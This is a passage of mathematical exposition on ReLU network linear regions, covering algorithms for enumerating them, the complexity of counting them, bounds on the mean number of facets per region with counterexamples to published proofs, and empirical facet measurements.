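In step 4, the pre-activation is linear along the edge, so its values at the two ends determine where it is zero. In step 5, a fold that cuts a two-dimensional face of a bounded region crosses exactly two of the face's edges, and the new edge joins the two crossing points. To find these pairs, the algorithm identifies the two-dimensional faces around each split edge by replacing one zero at a time in the edge's sign sequence, then matches split edges that share a face.

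Suppose the first three neurons of the running example have already divided the square from −2 to 2. The fourth neuron's pre-activation is −1/2 at (0, 0) and 1/2 at (0, 1), so the edge between these points splits halfway, at (0, 1/2). The edge from (0, 0) to (1, 0) likewise splits at (1/2, 0). Two edges on the square's boundary split at (−2, 1/2) and (1/2, −2). Joining the four new points produces the three straight pieces of the fourth neuron's fold.

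With two inputs, these edges are the facets, so counting them is enough. In higher dimensions, the facets and regions must then be derived from the edges' sign sequences. Berzins notes that this takes significant extra time and memory, because for some of the tested networks the program would have to store and group up to about 100 million cells.

Edge subdivision runs entirely on a GPU and handles millions of vertices and edges in seconds. Memory is its main limit. Berzins tested networks with four layers of 10, 20 or 40 neurons and up to ten inputs, and judged the method impractical above eight inputs even for small networks.

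The box adds vertices, since a d-dimensional cube has 2ᵈ corners and every fold that reaches its surface creates more vertices there. Berzins suggests starting from a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, which has only d + 1 corners.

### Two-dimensional slices

None of the three methods can handle networks with thousands of inputs. One can instead examine a two-dimensional plane in the input space, such as the plane through three training images. Two coordinates describe a point in the plane, and the first layer's pre-activations are linear in those coordinates, so the network restricted to the plane is a ReLU network with two inputs.

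*SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) computes the regions of such a slice exactly. It starts from a polygon in the plane, which the first layer's folds cut along straight lines. It finds the points where these lines cross, sorts them along each line and connects neighbouring points to form a graph. Each region corresponds to a closed loop in the graph.

To find a loop, the program takes an edge and searches for the shortest path back from one end to the other. It uses every interior edge twice, once in each direction, because a region lies on each side. Inside each loop, the next layer's folds are straight lines too, and the program repeats the procedure there.

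SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds for a single layer of 1,000 neurons with 8,002 inputs. For VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, SplineCam took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions. Its search for loops runs on a single processor thread, and large convolutional layers use a lot of memory. In tests with two inputs, Berzins's edge subdivision was about 20 times faster than SplineCam on average.

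The number of edges of a polygon in a slice is only a lower bound on the number of facets of the full region, because each edge lies on a different facet. A cube in 784 dimensions has 1,568 facets, but a slice through its centre parallel to two of its axes is a square with 4 edges. Humayun and colleagues found an average of 4 edges per region in every network they tabulated. Many lines crossing in a plane produce this average whatever the dimension of the original input space.

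They also report that a slice's statistics vary little with its orientation, and suggest that one slice may be enough to characterise the regions around an input. This is plausible for how densely regions are packed, but not for how many facets they have. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) leaves the efficient extension of SplineCam to higher-dimensional slices for future research.

### The hardness of counting regions

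Counting does not always require listing, as the formula for one hidden layer shows. Stargalla and colleagues ask whether an efficient algorithm could count the regions of any given network, and the answer depends on the definition of a region.

Two of their six definitions use activation patterns. One counts every pattern that occurs and the other counts only patterns whose region has nonzero volume, but in a generic network the two agree. The other four depend only on the function the network computes:

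- the smallest number of convex pieces that fit together face to face;
- the largest connected open sets on which the function is linear;
- the largest connected closed sets of this kind;
- the largest sets on which one linear formula holds, connected or not.

The four-neuron network has 10 regions under either pattern-based definition and 4 under each of the others, provided its output depends on the last neuron.

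An efficient algorithm can decide whether a network with one hidden layer has more than one region, under any of the six definitions. Counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six, as is counting the vertices of a polytope.

The proof uses networks built from graphs. Each input is a number attached to a point of the graph, and each neuron computes the difference between the numbers at the two ends of one edge. The sign of each difference directs that edge from the smaller number to the larger, so the directions cannot form a cycle. Each region corresponds to one way of directing the edges without a cycle, and counting these is known to be #P-complete. For a triangle, there are 2³ = 8 ways to direct the edges, two of which form a cycle, so the network has 6 regions.

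These networks have no biases, and in the triangle's network all three planes meet in a single line. Such coincidences make the count difficult, since for a generic network with one hidden layer the formula gives the answer immediately. The search failed on the house-price network because that network has too many regions to visit, not because of the coincidences behind the #P-hardness result.

Even deciding whether a network with two or more hidden layers has more than one region is NP-hard under the four function-based definitions. Stargalla and colleagues prove this by turning a logical formula into a network with two hidden layers whose inputs represent the formula's variables. The network outputs zero everywhere except close to the 0/1 inputs that satisfy the formula, so it has one region if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least two otherwise. An earlier proof by Wang needed networks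 whose depth grew with the number of inputs.

Approximate counting is hard too. With three or more hidden layers, the construction can ensure that a network with d inputs has one region if the formula has no solution and at least 2ᵈ + 1 regions (1,025 for ten inputs) if the formula has a solution. An algorithm that never overestimates the count and always reports more than 1/(2ᵈ + 1) of it could tell these cases apart, so approximating the count that well is NP-hard. Stargalla and colleagues prove a somewhat weaker result for two hidden layers, and the question is open for one hidden layer.

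None of the results for two or more layers covers activation regions, whose facets are the subject here. Under the pattern-based definitions, a network has more than one region if any first-layer weight is nonzero, so the proof does not carry over. It remains an open question how hard it is to approximate the number of activation regions in a deep network.

Stargalla and colleagues show that memory need not be an obstacle, because a program can count activation regions by testing each of the 2ⁿ conceivable patterns with LPs, without storing the ones it has found. For the network with 64 neurons, however, that means testing about 18 billion billion patterns, whereas the breadth-first search visits only the 5 million that occur.

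Breadth-first search solves n LPs for each region it visits, so the time per region is polynomial, but the total grows with the number of regions. Counting facets only for the regions around chosen inputs avoids searching them all. When Gaines and Bi stopped their searches at 8 million regions, they drew 10,000 points from the training data and computed the region around each point that the search had not reached. In the house-price network, an exact facet count for one of those regions takes 128 LPs.

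## Why the average region has at most 2d facets

The house-price network has d = 8 inputs, and its regions have 15.86 facets on average, just below 2d = 16. The mean is below 2d in every generic network with one hidden layer, regardless of width, and at most 4 in every generic network with two inputs, regardless of depth. Gaines and Bi state the 2d limit for all generic networks, but their proof has a gap for deep networks with three or more inputs, and a network with 22 neurons exceeds the limit.

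### One hidden layer

With one hidden layer, the folds are n hyperplanes. Suppose they arrive one at a time. The earlier hyperplanes divide each new one into pieces, and each piece cuts one existing region in two, so a new hyperplane adds as many regions as it has pieces. Those pieces are the regions of a smaller problem with one dimension fewer. Adding up the contributions gives the earlier formula for the number of regions:

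R = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d).

In the finished arrangement, the other n − 1 hyperplanes divide each hyperplane into pieces, and every piece is a facet. The number of facets is therefore

F = n · [C(n − 1, 0) + C(n − 1, 1) + … + C(n − 1, d − 1)].

For four inputs and eight neurons, R = 1 + 8 + 28 + 56 + 70 = 163 and F = 8 × (1 + 7 + 21 + 35) = 512. The mean is 2F/R = 1,024/163 = 6.28. With more neurons, the mean for four inputs climbs towards 8:

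| Neurons | Regions | Facets | Mean facets per region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 32 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 163 | 512 | 6.28 |
| 16 | 2,517 | 9,216 | 7.32 |
| 100 | 4,087,976 | 16,180,000 | 7.92 |
| 1,000 | 41.6 billion | 166 billion | 7.99 |

The mean cannot reach 2d. Since n · C(n − 1, i − 1) = i · C(n, i), this agrees with the earlier formula for the number of facets:

F = C(n, 1) + 2C(n, 2) + … + dC(n, d).

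No coefficient here is larger than d, and the C(n, 0) term is missing, so F is at most d(R − 1) and the mean, 2F/R, is less than 2d. As n grows, C(n, d) outgrows all the other terms, so F/R approaches d and the mean approaches 2d. When n is much larger than d, the mean is below 2d by about 2d/n.

The average region of a very wide layer therefore has about as many facets as a d-dimensional cube. It also has about as many corners as the cube. The hyperplanes meet at C(n, d) points, each point is a corner of 2ᵈ regions, and the number of regions is close to C(n, d), so the mean number of corners approaches 2ᵈ.

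The bound predates its use for neural networks. *Bounding the number of k-faces in arrangement of hyperplanes* (1991), by Fukuda and three co-authors, proves that the mean number of facets per region is below 2d for any arrangement of hyperplanes, including those with parallel hyperplanes or many hyperplanes through one point. For example, seven planes perpendicular to each of the three axes divide space into 8³ = 512 boxes with 1,344 facets. Each facet is shared by two boxes, so the mean is 5.25 facets per box, below the bound of 6.

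The limit of 2d is weak for networks with many inputs. If a generic one-layer network has n neurons and n is at most d, all 2ⁿ activation patterns occur and every neuron contributes a facet to every region, so the mean is exactly n. With 784 inputs and 1,568 neurons, the limit is 1,568 facets and the formulas give a mean of about 1,537. On average, about 98% of the neurons contribute a facet to a region.

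Some regions can have very many facets even when the mean is small. In *Rich Cells in an Arrangement of Hyperplanes*, Pach and co-authors call a region rich if every hyperplane contributes a facet to it. *Cells with many facets in arrangements of hyperplanes* shows that n hyperplanes can form at least C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d − 2) such regions when n is greater than d. In three dimensions, 100 planes can therefore form 101 regions with 100 facets each, while the mean over all regions stays below 6.

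### Removing neurons from a deep network

For deep networks, Gaines and Bi remove one neuron at a time, starting with the last layer. Suppose a last-layer neuron's fold h has p flat pieces and crosses existing facets in q places. Each piece of h cuts a region in two, so h adds p regions. Each piece is also a new facet, and each crossing splits an old facet in two, so h adds p + q facets. For the last neuron of the four-neuron network, p = 3 and q = 2.

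The mean is at most 2d exactly when F ≤ dR. If this holds before the neuron arrives, it still holds afterwards as long as p + q ≤ dp, or

q ≤ (d − 1)p.

With two inputs, h is made up of curves, and each crossing separates two consecutive pieces of a curve. An open curve has one fewer crossing than pieces, and a closed curve has either as many crossings as pieces or no crossings. So q ≤ p, and the mean is at most 4 at any depth.

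Fan and colleagues had already proved the bound of 4 for two inputs by looking at one region at a time. A line through a convex polygon crosses two of its sides. Cutting the polygon along the line splits those two sides and adds a new side to each half, so the total number of sides rises by 4 while the number of regions rises by 1. If the process starts with a square, the mean never exceeds 4. This argument counts the walls of the bounding box as sides, and the four-neuron network in its square from −2 to 2 has a mean of exactly 4.

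For more inputs, q ≤ (d − 1)p is the original inequality in one fewer dimension, with the pieces of the fold as regions and the crossings as facets. With one hidden layer, the fold is a flat hyperplane, and the inequality follows from the case of d − 1 inputs. In a deep network the fold bends, so Gaines and Bi treat it as a smaller structure of the same kind and apply the induction hypothesis to it.

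The gap arises because proving the hypothesis for a bent fold eventually requires removing early-layer neurons from it, and the counting rule can then fail. Suppose an early neuron's line crosses a closed fold in the plane twice, cutting it into two pieces. Removing the line joins them into one closed curve. Under the rule, putting the line back adds one piece per crossing, which gives 1 + 2 = 3 pieces, but the fold has only 2. This error is harmless with two inputs, because q ≤ p holds anyway, but it can be serious with three.

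### A network that exceeds the limit

For three inputs, the fold is a surface made of polygons, and the inequality q ≤ 2p says that these polygons have at most four sides on average. Whether this is true depends on the surface's shape. In a generic network, four edges of the surface meet at each of its vertices, so it has twice as many edges as vertices. For a closed surface with g handles (a sphere has none and a doughnut has one), Euler's formula then gives

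q = 2p + 4g − 4.

The inequality fails whenever the surface has two or more handles. The following network, which comes from neither paper, has a fold with 81 handles.

The first layer has 21 neurons, seven for each of the inputs x, y and z. Their folds are the planes x = 1, …, 7, y = 1, …, 7 and z = 1, …, 7. The second layer has a single neuron with pre-activation T(x) + T(y) + T(z), where, writing R(·) for ReLU,

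T(t) = 6R(t − 1) − 4R(t − 2) + 4R(3 − t) − 4R(t − 4) + 4R(t − 5) − 4R(t − 6) + 6R(t − 7) − 9.

The function T alternates between −1 and 1 at the integers t = 1, 2, …, 7, starting and ending at −1. It is linear between consecutive integers, and outside the interval [1, 7] it rises by 4 per unit of distance from the interval.

In each unit cube between the planes, the second-layer fold passes through the centre at right angles to a long diagonal. It therefore crosses all six faces in a hexagon and leaves two halves with 7 facets each. The fold also cuts all the unbounded boxes around the cubes:

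| Directions in which the box is unbounded | Boxes | Sides of the fold's piece |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 216 | 6 |
| 1 | 216 | 5 |
| 2 | 72 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 |

The fold has 512 pieces with 2,688 sides in total. Each side belongs to two pieces, so the fold crosses existing facets in 1,344 places. This agrees with Euler's formula, which gives 2 × 512 + 4 × 81 − 4 = 1,344. The fold divides the 512 boxes into 1,024 regions. Its pieces add 512 facets and its crossings add 1,344, so the number of facets rises from 1,344 to 3,200 and the mean per region rises from 5.25 to 6.25.

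Parallel planes are not generic, but tilting each plane slightly makes them so. The one-layer formulas then apply to the 21 planes and give 1,562 regions and 4,431 facets. The extra regions lie far away, where the formerly parallel planes now meet. The second-layer fold stays close to the cubes, where the tilt is too small to change its 512 pieces or its 1,344 crossings. With the fold included, the totals are 2,074 regions and 6,287 facets, so the mean is 12,574/2,074 ≈ 6.06 facets per region.

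Further small changes to the weights do not affect these counts, so the network is not in the negligible set of weight settings that the genericity assumption excludes. The claim that almost every network averages at most 2d facets per region is therefore too strong.

Adding neurons to the second layer raises the mean further. Ten neurons with the same weights but slightly different biases produce ten nested folds, each with 512 pieces and 1,344 crossings, and the mean rises to 6.88. With many more planes and nested folds, most regions become slabs cut from cubes, with 8 facets each, and the mean approaches 8. Neither paper's proof gives a limit for deep networks that depends only on d when d is at least 3.

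The construction needs carefully chosen weights, and Gaines and Bi found averages below 2d in all the small networks that they searched completely.

### The minimum for a single region

Gaines and Bi also prove that every region of a generic network, not just the average one, has at least min(n₁, d) facets, where n₁ is the number of neurons in the first layer.

When n₁ is at least d, the proof uses the earlier result that every region has a vertex. Exactly d folds meet at that vertex, and each contributes a facet to the region. The four-neuron network has two inputs and three first-layer neurons, so each of its regions has at least 2 facets, and three of them have exactly 2.

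When n₁ is less than d, restricting the inputs to the n₁ directions that affect the output leaves the facet counts unchanged. Every region has a vertex in that smaller space, so it has at least n₁ facets.

The same reduction tightens the upper bound. A generic network whose first layer has two neurons behaves like a network with two inputs, so its regions have at most 4 facets on average at any depth, even if it takes 784 inputs.

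These bounds rule out the claim in *Discrete Functional Geometry of ReLU Networks via ReLU Transition Graphs* that a region's facet count in a randomly initialised network follows a binomial distribution, as if each of the n neurons contributed a facet independently with probability p. The proof sketch assumes this independence without justifying it. For one layer with four inputs and eight neurons, a mean of 6.28 facets requires p = 0.785. The binomial distribution would then give about 1.4% of regions fewer than 4 facets, but no region of a generic network of this size has so few. The binomial mean is np, so p would also have to shrink roughly like 2d/n to keep the mean of a wide layer below 2d.

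### Adding a neuron can lower the mean

Gaines and Bi state that the mean number of facets per region rises with every neuron added to the last layer or to a new layer after it. They prove that a new fold adds more facets than regions. This does not guarantee a higher mean when there are already more facets than regions, because the ratio of new facets to new regions must exceed the existing ratio of facets to regions, F/R, which can be close to d.

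With one hidden layer, the mean number of facets rises as neurons are added. By the formula for F, this mean is twice the weighted average of the numbers i from 0 to d, with weights C(n, i). Adding a neuron multiplies each weight by (n + 1)/(n + 1 − i), which increases with i, so the average rises.

With two layers, the mean can fall, as an example that is not in their paper shows. Eight generic lines in the plane form 37 regions and 64 facets. Each facet is shared by two regions, so the mean is 128/37 ≈ 3.459. A second-layer fold that crosses only three unbounded regions has three pieces and two crossings, so it adds 3 regions and 5 facets, and the mean falls to 138/40 = 3.45.

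To build such a fold, let three of the first-layer neurons have pre-activations

y − 1,  x − 0.1y  and  −x − 0.1y.

The other five lines can be any lines with slopes between −2 and 2 that keep the arrangement generic. The second-layer neuron has pre-activation

ReLU(y − 1) − 10 ReLU(x − 0.1y) − 10 ReLU(−x − 0.1y) − C,

where C is a large constant. High above the origin, in the narrow wedge where |x| < 0.1y, only the first term is on, so the fold is the horizontal segment y = C + 1. When the fold leaves the wedge on the right, the second term switches on and the fold turns upward with slope 5. On the left it turns upward with slope −5. The five other lines and y = 1 are too shallow to reach it if C is large enough, so the fold meets only the two sides of the wedge.

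The example still holds after small changes to the weights, and it can be extended indefinitely by adding neurons. A second neuron with a larger C and slightly steeper arms has a fold that lies above the first without meeting it, and again adds 3 regions and 5 facets. After 100 such neurons, there are 337 regions and 564 facets, and the mean is 3.35. As more are added, the mean approaches 10/3 rather than 2d = 4. Gaines and Bi's proof that the mean converges to 2d covers only networks with one hidden layer. For deeper networks, they observed the mean approaching 2d in experiments.

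### Bounding boxes, zero biases and low rank

The earlier theorems of Fan and colleagues count the walls of their bounding cube as facets. For one hidden layer, the box raises their bound to 2d + O(1/n), where O(1/n) stands for a term that shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by n. They show that the bound is at most 2d + 1 once n exceeds 2d² + d. That is 21 neurons for three inputs, but more than 1.2 million for 784. Their other theorems compare as follows with the limits for walls that belong to neurons:

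| Setting | Bound by Fan and colleagues, including the box | Limit without the box |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 2d + O(1/n) | 2d |
| Two inputs, any depth | 4 | 4 |
| Zero biases | 3d − 2 + O(1/n) | 2d − 2 for one hidden layer |
| One hidden layer, first-layer weights of rank d₀ | 2d₀ + O(1/n) | 2d₀ |
| Zero biases, first-layer weights of rank d₀ | 2d₀ + d − 2 + O(1/n) | 2d₀ − 2 for one hidden layer |

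Fan and colleagues justify the zero-bias case by noting that programmers often set biases to zero before training. With zero biases, every first-layer hyperplane passes through the origin, so the regions are cones that come in opposite pairs. *Cells with many facets in arrangements of hyperplanes* applies here because each pair of cones corresponds to one region in a projective space of dimension d − 1. The mean number of facets per region in that space is below 2(d − 1) when the hyperplanes are otherwise in general position, which gives the 2d − 2 in the table.

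The remaining d in the bound of 3d − 2 comes from the box, and it overestimates the number of facets the box adds per region. The proof extends each of the cube's 2d walls to an infinite hyperplane, which meets about half of the regions. When n is large, most of the cones are so narrow that they leave the cube through a single wall, so the box adds about 1 facet per region and the mean approaches 2d − 1. For example, n lines through the centre of a square form 2n wedges. Each wedge has two walls on the lines, and the wedges together have 2n + 4 walls on the square's boundary, so the mean is 3 + 2/n, compared with the theorem's bound of 4 + O(1/n).

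A more serious problem is that the theorem covers networks of any depth, while its proof treats every neuron's fold as a flat hyperplane through the origin. Deeper folds can bend there. If the first-layer pre-activations are x, y and −x − y, a second-layer neuron with pre-activation

ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−x − y)

has a fold made of two rays, one in the direction (1, −2) and the other in the direction (−2, 1). These directions are not opposite, so the fold is not a straight line. The proof therefore establishes the bound only for one hidden layer.

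For two and three inputs, there is another proof of the 2d − 2 limit without the box, as long as no fold fills a whole region. With two inputs, the regions are wedges with at most 2 facets. With three inputs, the folds divide a sphere around the origin into polygons, and Euler's formula implies that these polygons have fewer than four sides on average, at any depth. Neither argument covers deep networks with four or more inputs.

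The low-rank theorems are about networks after training. The rank d₀ of the first layer's weight matrix is the number of independent input directions to which the layer responds. Fan and colleagues cite evidence that training pushes weight matrices towards low rank and conclude that regions become simpler. Without the box, the one-layer bound is correct, because the regions have the same facet counts as those of a network with d₀ inputs.

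The low-rank bounds can fail when the inputs are restricted to the box. For example, with two inputs, n parallel vertical lines (so d₀ = 1) cut a square into n + 1 strips. Each strip has a left wall, a right wall, a top and a bottom, so every region has 4 facets instead of roughly 2. The proof counts the top of the square as one piece, although the lines cut it into n + 1.

The theorems also require the rank to be exactly d₀. Training usually leaves small but nonzero weights in the remaining directions, so the matrix still has full rank. The nearly parallel folds then meet far from the data and create regions that the low-rank bound does not account for. Inside a box that excludes those intersections, a nearly low-rank layer can still divide the inputs much as an exactly low-rank one would.

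### Regions with as many facets as neurons

Fan and colleagues construct a region with the maximum of n facets. They start with a region where all first-layer neurons are on and use each later neuron to cut off a corner. Inside the region, the first-layer outputs are linear functions of the input, so a suitable combination of them produces any wall they need.

A triangle shows how this works. Let the first-layer pre-activations be x, y and 1 − x − y, which are all positive inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Call the neurons' outputs z₁, z₂ and z₃, and add three second-layer neurons:

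- z₁ + z₂ − 1/4 is positive where x + y > 1/4, which cuts off the corner (0, 0);
- z₂ + z₃ − 1/4 is positive where x < 3/4, which cuts off the corner (1, 0);
- z₁ + z₃ − 1/4 is positive where y < 3/4, which cuts off the corner (0, 1).

The region where all six neurons are on is a hexagon, so every neuron contributes a facet. Deeper layers can add facets in the same way if each layer has at least d neurons, but a narrower layer can prevent this. For example, if the first layer has a single neuron, all later folds are parallel to its hyperplane, so no region has more than 2 facets.

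This construction works with finite weights, and small changes to them do not remove any of the facets. It produces one region with many facets, but the average is still at most 2d. The network with the hexagon has two inputs, so its regions have at most 4 facets on average.

Fan and colleagues also describe a two-layer network whose average region, they argue, has about n facets, where n is now the number of first-layer neurons. In three or more dimensions, n hyperplanes through a common point can form a cone with n facets. Suppose that inside the cone neuron n is on and all the other first-layer neurons are off. Each second-layer neuron has pre-activation

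b − zₙ − μ(z₁ + … + zₙ₋₁),

with its own positive bias b and a very large weight μ. (The printed formula includes only d of the n first-layer neurons, which would let the fold pass straight through the cone's other sides.) Inside the cone, the fold is the flat slice zₙ = b. Many second-layer neurons cut the cone into many slabs, each with n or n + 1 facets. If the folds stopped at the sides of the cone, these slabs would eventually outnumber all the other regions, and the mean would be about n.

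The folds stop there only if μ is infinite, and otherwise continue outside the cone. All the first-layer hyperplanes pass through one point, so along any ray from that point, the output of a neuron that is on is proportional to the distance from the point. The sum zₙ + μ(z₁ + … + zₙ₋₁) therefore takes every positive value, including b, in every region where at least one first-layer neuron is on. This means the fold cuts every region except the one where all first-layer neurons are off.

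With three inputs and n = 10, the first layer forms 92 regions and 180 facets. Each second-layer fold cuts 91 of those regions, only one of which is the cone. The other 90 cuts produce slivers whose thickness is proportional to 1/μ, but thin regions count as much as thick ones in the mean. The fold also crosses at most 177 of the first-layer facets, because it misses those of the region where all neurons are off, which has at least 3. If the second-layer neurons share the same μ and differ in b, their folds never cross, so each neuron adds 91 regions and at most 91 + 177 = 268 facets. The mean therefore stays under 5.9, far below the 10 that the construction is meant to give, however many second-layer neurons there are and however large μ is.

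## Facet counts measured in untrained and trained networks

The limit of 2d applies to mean facet counts. It doesn't determine how many facets the regions of actual networks have or whether training changes the number. Researchers have measured facet counts in two ways. A full search finds every region and gives each one equal weight in the average, however small it is. Sampling counts the facets of regions that contain chosen inputs, usually random ones, so large regions turn up more often than small ones. The two methods can give very different averages for the same network.

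### Full searches of small networks

Gaines and Bi's three-cluster networks had 2 to 5 inputs and 1 to 4 hidden layers of 4, 8 or 16 neurons. They trained each one for ten epochs (passes through the data) and report five runs for each combination, each with new data. The mean numbers of facets per region were:

| Inputs | Neurons per layer | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
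| 2 | 4 | 2.91 | 3.37 | 3.52 | 3.63 |
| 2 | 8 | 3.46 | 3.75 | 3.82 | 3.85 |
| 2 | 16 | 3.74 | 3.87 | 3.91 | 3.94 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.73 | 4.68 | 4.91 | 5.13 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.99 | 5.56 | 5.70 | 5.76 |
| 3 | 16 | 5.55 | 5.80 | 5.88 | 5.91 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 5.21 | 5.85 | 6.17 |
| 4 | 8 | 6.28 | 7.25 | 7.47 | 7.70 |
| 4 | 16 | 7.32 | 7.72 | 7.82 | 7.85 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.00 | 5.34 | 5.65 | 5.50 |
| 5 | 8 | 7.23 | 8.77 | 8.54 | 8.25 |
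| 5 | 16 | 9.02 | 9.61 | 9.78 | 9.80 |

With four layers of 16 neurons, the mean facet counts are within about 2% of 2d. The counts for individual regions have a single peak just below 2d and a longer tail on the right.

Training does not affect the one-layer column, because the formulas for regions and facets determine a generic one-layer network's mean number of facets per region regardless of its weights. Training can only change how the facets are distributed among the regions and which regions contain the data.

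With five inputs and 8 neurons per layer, the mean facet count falls from 8.77 to 8.25 as layers are added. This may be chance, because the standard deviation between runs is 0.27 with two layers and 1.38 with four. With five inputs and 4 neurons per layer, the network's output depends on only four directions in the input space, so the comparison value is 8 instead of 10.

### Random points in untrained networks

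Fan and colleagues sampled regions from two larger networks, one with hidden layers of 40 and 20 neurons and the other with hidden layers of 80 and 40. They drew 8,000 random points from the cube where each of three inputs lies between −1 and 1, found the regions containing them, and discarded duplicate regions. They tried four standard methods for randomly initializing the weights (Xavier uniform, Xavier normal, Kaiming and orthogonal), set every bias to 0.01, and repeated each experiment five times.

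They call a region simple if it has fewer facets than half the number of neurons. The larger network has 120 neurons, so its threshold is 60, and every region they found was simple under all four recipes. Doubling the width did not increase the facet counts. (The paper describes the quantity in this first histogram both as faces and as simplices, the pieces into which a polytope can be divided, and these are different numbers.)

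Depth also had little effect on facet counts. Networks with 5 or 8 layers of 20 to 160 neurons had many more regions than shallower ones, but most regions still had few facets. In a network with four hidden layers of 40 neurons, most regions had between 4 and 10 facets.

The 8,000 sample points can reach fewer than a tenth of each network's regions, because a generic first layer of 80 neurons already divides three-dimensional space into 85,401 regions and later layers add more. The missed regions are also unusually small. With Xavier uniform weights and biases of 0.01, a typical first-layer plane passes about 0.04 from the origin, and roughly two thirds of the points where three such planes meet lie within 0.25 of the origin. Only about 65 of the sample points fall inside that ball. Most of the sample lies further out, where the regions look like cones cut off by the cube.

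Fan and colleagues then set every bias in the 80-and-40 network to 0, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, and found more regions as the bias grew. The increase is an effect of the sampling, because with larger biases more regions are large enough for a random point to hit. Multiplying every bias and every input by ten multiplies every pre-activation by ten, so no neuron switches on or off. For the same weights, the regions with biases of 0.1 are therefore the regions with biases of 0.01 magnified ten times, with the same number of facets. Of the four settings, only a bias of exactly 0 gives a different arrangement.

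### An image classifier with 784 inputs

Fan and colleagues trained their version of LeNet-5 on MNIST handwritten digits. They used hit-and-run to examine 200 regions around images of uniform random noise, and found a mean of 1,677 facets per region, out of 26,796 inequalities. According to the paper's text, no region had more than 2,000 facets, but according to the histogram's caption, none had more than 5,000.

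The mean is about 6% of the number of inequalities and about 7% more than 2d, which is 1,568. Hit-and-run can miss facets, so the true mean for these regions may be higher. The limit of 2d applies to the average over all regions of a generic network, so a higher mean here does not contradict it. The 200 noise images are more likely to fall in large regions, and LeNet-5 is a convolutional network that reuses the same weights at many positions in the image, so its folds may coincide in ways the theorem excludes.

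The walls of the surrounding box are a more serious complication, because a randomly drawn pixel value is often very close to 0 or 1. If the count includes hits on these walls, they could make up to 1,568 of the 1,677 facets, leaving a mean of only 109 neighbouring regions found.

The same paper shows two-dimensional slices of another MNIST network, with hidden layers of 7, 7 and 6 neurons, during 480 epochs of training. The number of regions in the slice grew, and almost all of them were triangles or quadrilaterals. Fan and colleagues assume that a complicated region has a complicated slice, and conclude that the full regions are simple too. But in a generic network with 7 first-layer neurons, every full region has at least 7 facets, roughly twice the number of sides of most regions in the slices.

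### Why random points find more facets

Suppose a network's regions inside some bounded set have volumes V and facet counts F. A random point falls in a region with probability proportional to its volume, so the mean facet count over random points is

mean(VF)/mean(V) = mean(F) + cov(V, F)/mean(V),

where cov(V, F) is the covariance of volume and facet count. It is positive when larger regions tend to have more facets, and sampling then gives too high a mean. Discarding repeats removes this bias only if there are enough points to hit nearly every region. When a region's share of the volume is tiny, its chance of being hit at least once is still proportional to its volume.

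Regions can differ greatly in volume. In Gaines and Bi's networks with two inputs and 8 neurons per layer, the average area of a bounded region rose from 1.45 with one layer to 109 with four, even though the number of regions rose from 37 to about 497. The cluster centres lay in a square of area 100, so a few enormous regions must account for most of the average.

Random geometry gives an idea of how large the bias can be. A Poisson hyperplane tessellation divides space with infinitely many random hyperplanes, spread evenly and independently. Its typical cell is one chosen with every cell equally likely, as in a full search. Its zero cell contains a fixed point, such as the origin. Since the hyperplanes are placed without regard to that point, the zero cell corresponds to the region around a random input.

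The typical cell has the same mean number of faces of every dimension as a cube, and so 2d facets, as Gusakova, Kabluchko and Thäle (2026), in *Poisson hyperplanes in constant curvature spaces*, note in restating a classical result. It holds even if some directions are more common than others. The zero cell follows the distribution of the typical cell weighted by volume. When all directions are equally likely, the formula from *Expected f-vector of the Poisson Zero Polytope and Random Convex Hulls* (2019) gives its mean number of facets as

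d ∫ (π/2 + ix)ᵈ⁻¹ / (cosh x)ᵈ⁺¹ dx,

where the integral runs over all real x and i is the imaginary unit. For two inputs, this equals π²/2. The values for other dimensions are:

| Inputs | Typical cell | Cell around a fixed point | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.93 | 1.23 |
| 3 | 6 | 8.58 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 8 | 12.8 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 10 | 17.6 | 1.76 |
| 8 | 16 | 34.5 | 2.16 |
| 10 | 20 | 47.8 | 2.39 |

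The ratio keeps growing with the dimension d. Kabluchko (2021) proves in *Face numbers of high-dimensional Poisson zero cells* that the zero cell's mean number of facets is close to 1.45d^1.5 when d is large. For 784 inputs this is about 31,800 facets, which is more than the total number of inequalities in LeNet-5, so the model with infinitely many hyperplanes cannot describe that network.

Small cells lower the average facet count over all cells. In *Small cells in a Poisson hyperplane tessellation*, Bonnet (2017) proves in several general settings that very small cells tend to have as few facets as possible. In the plane, these cells are tiny triangles, which a full search counts but random points almost never hit.

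Larger regions tend to have more facets, but not always. A random point in the square from −2 to 2 falls in a region of the four-neuron network with 2.71 facets on average, slightly fewer than the average of 2.8 across all ten regions. The largest region, 0000, covers a quarter of the square and has only 2 facets.

### Counts from a grid

A grid of points has a further problem if the facets are also counted from it. *Discrete Functional Geometry of ReLU Networks via ReLU Transition Graphs* reports experiments on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers, using a 100 by 100 grid on the square [−1, 1]². Each activation pattern found on the grid counts as a region, and regions are neighbours if their patterns differ in one neuron. The mean number of neighbours was 3.57 with 16 neurons per layer, 3.42 with 32 and 3.10 with 64.

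In Gaines and Bi's full searches, the mean facet count rises with width and is 3.87 for two layers of 16 neurons. The grid count is lower because the grid misses regions that fall between its points, along with every facet they share with other regions. Wider networks have smaller regions, so the grid misses more of them. It also leaves out any neighbours that regions at the edge of the square have outside it.

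In another experiment in the same paper, a network with 1,024 neurons per layer produced 9,998 patterns on the 10,000 grid points. Almost every point was in a region of its own, so a finer grid would probably have found many more. Dhayalkar (2025), in *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph*, had used a grid of 100,000 points, but the neighbour graph for the largest network, with four layers of 128 neurons, still had 4.4 separate parts on average. The true graph for a square is connected, so the grid must have missed some of the regions linking those parts.

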